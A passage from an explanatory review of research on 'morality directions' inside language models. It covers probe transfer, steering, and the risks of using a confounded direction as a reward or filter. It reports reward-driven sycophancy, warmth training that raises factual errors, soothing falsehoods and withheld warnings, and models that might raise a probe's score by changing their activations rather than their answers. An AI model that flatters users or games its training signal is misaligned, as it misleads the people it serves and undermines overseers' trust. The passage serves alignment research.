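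Only one class, the vices of degradation and impurity, transferred well in both directions. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to similar negative sentiment in the two languages, so sentiment is a plausible explanation for their clearest success.

Transfer between languages was uneven in the other classes. For care and for betrayal, Chinese probes did 28 to 29 percentage points better on English than English probes did on Chinese. English probes transferred better for the virtues of sanctity and authority, by 30 and 22 points. Probes for cheating, loyalty and disobedience transferred poorly in both directions. Hu and colleagues suggest cultural reasons, such as a broader Confucian idea of benevolence. Differences in labelling could also contribute, because the Chinese dictionary lists refusing bribes under loyalty, while an English one would probably list it under fairness.

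The failures are evidence against the idea that the probes detect only valence. If they detected only whether text was pleasant, they should have transferred about equally well for every concern. At least some of the probes must use more specific information, which doesn't carry over to the other language.

A separate ten-way probe supports this. It classified 65.6 percent of the English examples correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Someone who knew only whether each example described a virtue or a vice could guess correctly 20 percent of the time. The probe therefore detects much more than valence, but it could get the rest from vocabulary, since many examples contain a word from the moral dictionary. The transfer test limits how much vocabulary can explain, but it doesn't rule out valence.

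### Virtue, vice and a smelly temple

Hu and colleagues also computed a difference of means from vice to virtue for each concern and steered the model with it. The model continued short story openings, and GPT-5 judged whether each continuation was virtuous, vicious or neutral. At the strongest positive setting, the share of virtuous continuations rose from 65 to 92 percent for care and from 36 to 76 percent for fairness, but only from 58 to 61 percent for loyalty. At the strongest negative setting, that share fell to between 14 and 20 percent for all five concerns.

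Some of these changes are clearly moral. When an elderly woman drops her groceries, the narrator is too busy to help under negative steering and offers to carry them under positive steering. Others are only changes of mood. In a story about visiting a historic temple, where nobody behaves well or badly, the narrator is disgusted by the temple's stench under negative steering and admires its serene atmosphere under positive steering.

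A mixture of moral content and valence would produce both kinds of change, and we would expect one from texts in which every virtue is also pleasant. Valence could also explain how the vectors overlap. Adding any of the five vectors, even those for fairness and loyalty, made the ten-way probe less likely to detect degradation. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that virtue requires distance from degradation, but a shared component of pleasantness would have the same effect.

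### Which explanations remain

The table sorts the results by what they exclude. It also includes two earlier findings that bear on valence.

| Result | Excludes vocabulary? | Excludes convention? | Excludes valence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-verb pairs transfer to new types | Yes, for specific words | No | Possibly for pleasant words, not for pleasant outcomes |
| Six moral directions share a component | No | No | No |
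| Dilemmas overlap with their own concerns | No | No | Yes, for valence common to all concerns |
| Moral violations differ from norm breaches | No | Yes, in the vignettes | Only for average word sentiment |
| Some probes transfer between English and Chinese | Yes, for wording specific to one language | No | No |
| Models separate harm to others from harm to oneself in the twin pairs of Liga and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly |
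| Good deeds steer choices more than favourable events in the study by La Cava and Tagarelli | Partly | No | Largely, for pleasant events |

Vocabulary is the easiest explanation to reject, because two methods show that a probe can work when the words change. Only the comparison with norm breaches tests directly for convention, and its separation on real posts was weak. The most direct control for valence is La Cava and Tagarelli's comparison with pleasant events.

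No single direction has yet passed all three tests, so these exclusions together do not show that morality directions are free of all three confounds. The results concern different directions, computed from different texts in different models, and even two directions with the same label can be almost at right angles. The direction that outperformed pleasant events might track good manners, and the directions that differ from bad manners might track how upsetting an act is.

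## What happens when a confounded direction becomes a training target?

The harm from a leftover confound depends on whether developers use the direction as a reward, a steering vector or a filter.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is based on a morality direction, an answer's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction. Over many rounds, training becomes a search for the highest-scoring answers the model can write.

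Steering involves no such search. In the two-number layer, adding the 0.8/0.6 blend raises goodness by 0.8 and valence by 0.6 for any text. The steered model may then rate things as better without acting any better. In work by Liga and colleagues, steering made mocking a crying child score similarly to comforting one. A model steered this way while checking a plan could approve a harmful one.

A filter removes low-scoring texts from training data or picks the highest-scoring of several answers. With the same blend, a cut-off at zero would delete the electrician's harsh warning and keep the car dealer's soothing lie.

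### How a mixed reward shifts the answers

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether his chest pain can wait until after his holiday. The model could give many answers, which differ in how good and how pleasant they are. Let *m* be an answer's moral goodness and *s* its valence, and let the reward be

*r* = *a*·*m* + *b*·*s*.

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes the ideal result of this training as an exponential tilt. The tilt multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

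Now suppose that goodness and valence follow a joint bell curve among the available answers, with standard deviations σₘ and σₛ and correlation ρ. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, and the reward adds a linear term to it. Completing the square shows that the curve keeps its shape and only its centre moves. Mean goodness changes by

β(*a*σₘ² + *b*ρσₘσₛ),

and mean valence changes by

β(*b*σₛ² + *a*ρσₘσₛ).

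In the formula for goodness, *a*σₘ² is the effect of rewarding goodness. The other term is a side effect of rewarding valence. It raises goodness if pleasant answers tend to be better and lowers it if they tend to be worse.

The table uses the 0.8/0.6 blend with β = 1 and assumes that valence varies twice as much as goodness (σₘ = 1, σₛ = 2).

| Correlation of goodness and valence among the answers | Change in goodness | Change in valence | Change in reward |
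|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.76 | +3.68 | +3.62 |
| 0 | +0.80 | +2.40 | +2.08 |
| −0.8 | −0.16 | +1.12 | +0.54 |

When someone wants help with a thank-you letter, the more pleasant answers are usually also better, so training on the mixed reward improves both pleasantness and quality. The chest-pain question is closer to the bottom row, because urgent advice would frighten the person but reassuring them would be dangerous. Training then makes the answers more pleasant but slightly worse. The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the drop in quality.

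Goodness falls when ρ is below −*a*σₘ/(*b*σₛ), which is −0.67 here. The harm therefore depends on how often and how strongly pleasantness and rightness conflict among the answers a model could give. Averaging over prompts can hide the harm, because mean goodness still rises by 1.57 if one prompt in ten resembles the bottom row and the rest resemble the top row.

The blend's correlation of 0.96 with goodness in ordinary text doesn't rule this out, because the correlation depends on which answers are available. The reward's correlation with goodness is 0.93 in the table's top row and −0.22 in the bottom row. For a fixed amount of drift from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, the change in goodness equals this correlation times the gain in goodness that a purely moral reward would produce.

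The same correlations determine what a filter does.

| Filter | Goodness and valence when ρ = 0.8 | Goodness and valence when ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the higher-scoring half of the texts | +0.74 and +1.54 | −0.17 and +1.21 |
| Choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers | +1.63 and +3.42 | −0.38 and +2.68 |

In the conflict case, filtering by choosing from 16 answers lowers goodness by more than twice as much as reinforcement learning at β = 1.

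### Other results on misspecified rewards

Part of the result holds without assuming a bell curve. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that weak optimisation changes any trait of the answers by about β times the trait's covariance with the reward. Under strong optimisation, the direction of the change can reverse, because a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others. A reward that improves a model in a short training run could therefore make it worse in a longer one.

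Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

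They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and decreased on those where it was higher for correction. As in the worked example, the same reward made answers worse on some prompts and better on others.

Their formula also implies a limit on the harm. If a model agrees with a false belief with probability *p*, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 percent of the time. Training therefore has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with the false belief, unless the gap in rewards is very large.

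*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It treats the measure as the goal plus an error and examines how the goal behaves when the measure is very high. If the goal and the error follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the measure.

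The chest-pain case fails this condition. If goodness is the goal, the error is the reward minus goodness, or −0.2*m* + 0.6*s*. At ρ = −0.8, the error has a variance of 1.86, while goodness has a variance of 1. Among answers above a high reward threshold, mean goodness then falls by about 0.29 for each unit the threshold rises. At ρ = 0.8, mean goodness rises by about 0.49 per unit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve and tend to occur where the goal is low. Increasing the measure then drives the goal toward its minimum. If a morality direction gave a few bad answers enormous scores, strong training could do much more damage than the table shows.

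### Steering Arena

Steering Arena, a public game, provides some evidence of what people find when they search for text that scores high on a morality direction. An independent researcher with almost no budget reported on it in June 2026. The researcher used a language model to draft 135 pairs of responses on 15 themes, such as empathy, fairness and privacy. One response in each pair was more considerate of people than the other. The direction came from a linear probe on the last-token activations of OLMo-3-32B, a base model. The researcher projected sentiment and text length out of the direction and labelled the result "pro-human values".

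The direction had a cosine of about zero with a new sentiment direction computed from separate texts, and about 0.15 with a direction for taking action rather than staying passive. The researcher also wrote six value-flip pairs, in which both options are equally assertive but one is kind and the other cruel. In one pair, someone confronts an issue directly and either treats everyone with respect or humiliates everyone publicly. The kind option scored higher on the direction in all six pairs, which would happen by chance once in 64 attempts.

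These pairs are good evidence against assertiveness as the explanation, but not against politeness or pleasantness, because treating people with respect is both more polite and more pleasant than humiliating them.

A difference of means and a linear discriminant, computed from the same pairs, had cosines of only 0.40 to 0.44 with the probe's direction, so a developer would have to choose between targets that agree only partly. Accuracy didn't help in choosing a layer, because the direction separated held-out pairs perfectly at all five layers tested. Steering worked cleanly only at layer 24 of 64. It worked at moderate strength at layer 32 and had almost no effect at layers 40 and 48.

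Visitors to the game submit a short text. The server puts it in front of 16 neutral prompts and measures how far it moves the model's activations toward or away from the direction. There were about 170 entries, ranked on a pro-human and an anti-human leaderboard. The top pro-human entry told the model to answer understanding that human beings are infinitely valuable. The top anti-human entry described the coming answer as full of contempt and impatience.

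Strings of brackets and smileys also did well, beating phrases such as "be kind and honest". The researcher suspected that these strings were shifting the activations at random, and compared each entry's shift along the direction with its typical shift along random directions. One such string rose from 17th place to 10th in this comparison, so its effect was not just random movement. But no entry shifted the activations along the direction by more than about twice as much as along a typical random one, so even the best entries changed a lot besides the intended property.

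To see which entries would work on other models, the researcher computed new directions from the same pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B and scored 80 entries on all three models.

| Entries | Share that kept their sign on both other models | Rank correlation between OLMo and Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 pro-human | 33% | −0.45 |
| Top 30 anti-human | 80% | +0.43 |

The top pro-human entries had matching signs on both of the other models only slightly more often than the 25 percent expected by chance. Statements about the infinite value of human beings scored about +0.03 on OLMo but were negative on Llama 70B, while "Humans are evil" was negative on all three models. The strings of symbols transferred about as often as ordinary prose.

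Contempt for people seems to look similar in different models, but the search for the most pro-human text mostly turned up quirks of one model. The researcher suggests that the positive end of the direction may mix with flattery, politeness or following instructions in ways that differ between models. This is worrying because a training target uses the positive end.

The experiment is small. The percentages correspond to 10 and 24 entries out of 30, all the scores depend on one set of 135 pairs and 16 prompts, and visitors chose what to submit. Nobody trained a model on the scores, and a shift in activations does not establish a change in behavior. The researcher planned a blind test in which people would compare 200 pairs of steered and unsteered texts for kindness, but had not finished it when the results appeared.

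### Training on a model's own activations

Other researchers have trained models on readings of the models' own activations, mostly for goals that are easier to check than morality. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that guides reinforcement learning with a score read at the last token.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a linear probe on the model's hidden states to estimate expected reward, and refits the probe as training proceeds. With Qwen3 4B, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.834, higher than those of any small neural network tried in its place. Bias in this estimate is less dangerous than bias in a training target, because a separate reward still defines success.

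*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probe readings as the reward for training Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. One pair of probes finds claims in the model's answer that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. A stronger model with web search supplied the labels for training the probes.

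The trained system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from flagging and correcting claims while the model was writing. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 percentage points, and inserting them into the text accounted for another 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. On its own, the trained model made only 10 percent fewer false claims. It made about as many claims overall as before, so the improvement was not just a result of more caution.

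A model trained to raise a probe's score can do so by writing better text or by changing its activations so that the same text scores higher. Prasad and colleagues blocked the second route by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found that the model learned the intended behaviour rather than evading the probes, but they caution that further optimisation could change this.

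Freezing the probe's model does not fix a confound, because the car dealer's lie would score just as well on the frozen copy and training would still favour it. Prasad and colleagues could check their probes against facts, but a web search can't settle whether it was right to frighten someone with an answer.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) comes closer to a moral target. The method starts from 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest". It trains a small add-on that shifts the model's activations in opposite directions depending on its setting, with constraints that keep the text coherent. Checking a few examples then shows which setting makes the model more honest.

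Clark tested the result on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values, such as whether a white lie is acceptable to avoid blame. On Gemma 3 1B, the steering score was 6.9 times that of telling the model to be honest or dishonest. Larger models gave less consistent results. So training on an internal contrast can affect answers to moral questions very different from the training examples. But the word "honest" is also more pleasant and more approved than "dishonest". The steering score also doesn't show whether the answers are morally better, because it measures control over them and the more honest choice in a dilemma is not always the better one.

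### Which failures to expect

The best evidence about soothing falsehoods comes from training on tone alone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the original models' when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

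Fine-tuning three of the models on cold, concise rewrites did not have this effect, changing their error rates by between −13 and +3 points. Warmth rather than fine-tuning therefore probably caused the errors, although the two styles may have differed in other ways. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives a medical example. Most models reject the false claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response".

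These results resemble the worked example with *a* = 0, where the reward is pure valence. Goodness (here, accuracy) then changes by β*b*ρσₘσₛ, which is negative wherever the truth is unwelcome. The comparison is loose because Ibrahim and colleagues used example answers instead of a reward.

| Failure | Related observation | What a confounded morality direction would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing falsehoods | Training for warmth increased errors and agreement with false beliefs | Favour reassurance where the truth is unpleasant |
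| Withheld warnings | Steering one model toward positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests | Make frightening but necessary warnings rarer |
| Deference to custom | Endorsement by a majority or by experts changed models' moral answers | Excuse popular wrongs and criticise unpopular right acts, such as reporting colleagues |

The right-hand column is inference, since none of these observations comes from training on a morality direction. The inference about soothing falsehoods has the strongest support, because training on a closely related property produced them. The inference about deference to custom is the most speculative, because nobody has measured how much approval or conventionality a morality direction contains.

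### Can developers make the target safer?

The simplest precaution is weak optimisation. In the worked example, halving β halves every change, which limits the damage where pleasantness and rightness conflict but also halves the benefit everywhere else. It doesn't turn a loss into a gain. Weak optimisation helps most against rare answers with extreme scores, which matter only when optimisation is strong enough to produce them.

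Computing the direction from crossed pairs addresses the cause by reducing *b*, the weight on valence. This weight doesn't have to be zero, because mean goodness can't fall, whatever the correlation, as long as *b*σₛ is smaller than *a*σₘ. If valence varies twice as much as goodness, the weight on valence has to be less than half the weight on goodness. The 0.8/0.6 blend fails this test, but a direction with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 passes. At ρ = −0.8 and β = 1, it raises mean goodness by 0.32. But crossed pairs help only with the confounds that researchers have thought to cross, and training may exploit others.

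Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They do not test this penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy.

An equivalent penalty for valence would stop the answers from becoming more pleasant. In the worked example, goodness would then rise by 0.29 at both ρ = 0.8 and ρ = −0.8. This removes the harm in the conflict case but gives up most of the gain in the ordinary case, where better answers are more pleasant. Removing valence from the reward, without forbidding pleasant answers, raises goodness by 0.80 in both cases. A penalty would therefore be most useful if it applied only where pleasantness and rightness conflict, much as Shapira and colleagues apply theirs only to prompts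 that contain a false belief. This requires detecting such cases reliably, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training can exploit a detector's errors.

Developers could also use several directions at once. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining imperfect measures as a topic for future work. Whether this helps depends on how the errors are related. Averaging 0.8*m* + 0.6*s* and 0.8*m* − 0.6*s* leaves only goodness, but averaging ten directions that all overvalue pleasantness does not reduce the bias. In Steering Arena, directions from different methods had similar confounds even though their cosines were low. Requiring a high score on several models would have excluded most of the top pro-human entries, but a soothing lie could still score well on every model.

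One researcher suspects that a model's conception of goodness consists of a generic component and several subtler ones, with fewer than ten accounting for most of the variation. If so, a single direction would miss distinctions that matter in hard cases, which is another reason to use more than one.

Gans's analysis favours keeping the criteria separate instead of adding them up before training. A strongly optimised model produces almost only the answers that are best for one fixed set of weights. If developers later decide that honesty should count for more and pleasantness for less, the better answers may be too rare to find. Developers can still change the weights if the system generates varied answers, scores each on several criteria and applies the weights at the end. Gans's proof assumes that this system can always find the best available answer, which would take a lot of computation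 in practice. Choosing the answer afterwards also doesn't correct a confounded moral score.

Trainers could instead base the target on verdicts and reasons. They would ask the model whether an act is right, whom it affects, and whether the verdict would change if the tone or the local custom were different, much as Turiel questioned children. They would then reward answers that match those of careful judges. To do well, the model would have to give reasons that a measure of pleasantness can't capture, such as that the electrician's shout may save the apprentice's life.

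A model trained on its verdicts and reasons can learn to write reasons people approve of without relying on them. Clark objects to rewarding outputs because a model may produce text that its evaluators like while computing something they would reject. Developers could train on verdicts and reasons but keep the morality direction out of training, as an independent check. If the direction's readings began to differ from the model's answers, people could examine those answers.

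Ordinary human-preference rewards have many of the same confounds. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that are supportive and save the user's face, or that match the raters' own mistaken beliefs. A confounded direction could still improve on such a reward if it gave these qualities less weight. To compare the two fairly, one would train the same model on each, allow equal drift from its original behaviour, and compare the answers on crossed cases. Using both rewards together might not be safer. If both favour reassurance over a necessary warning, their agreement would make the wrong answer look better supported.
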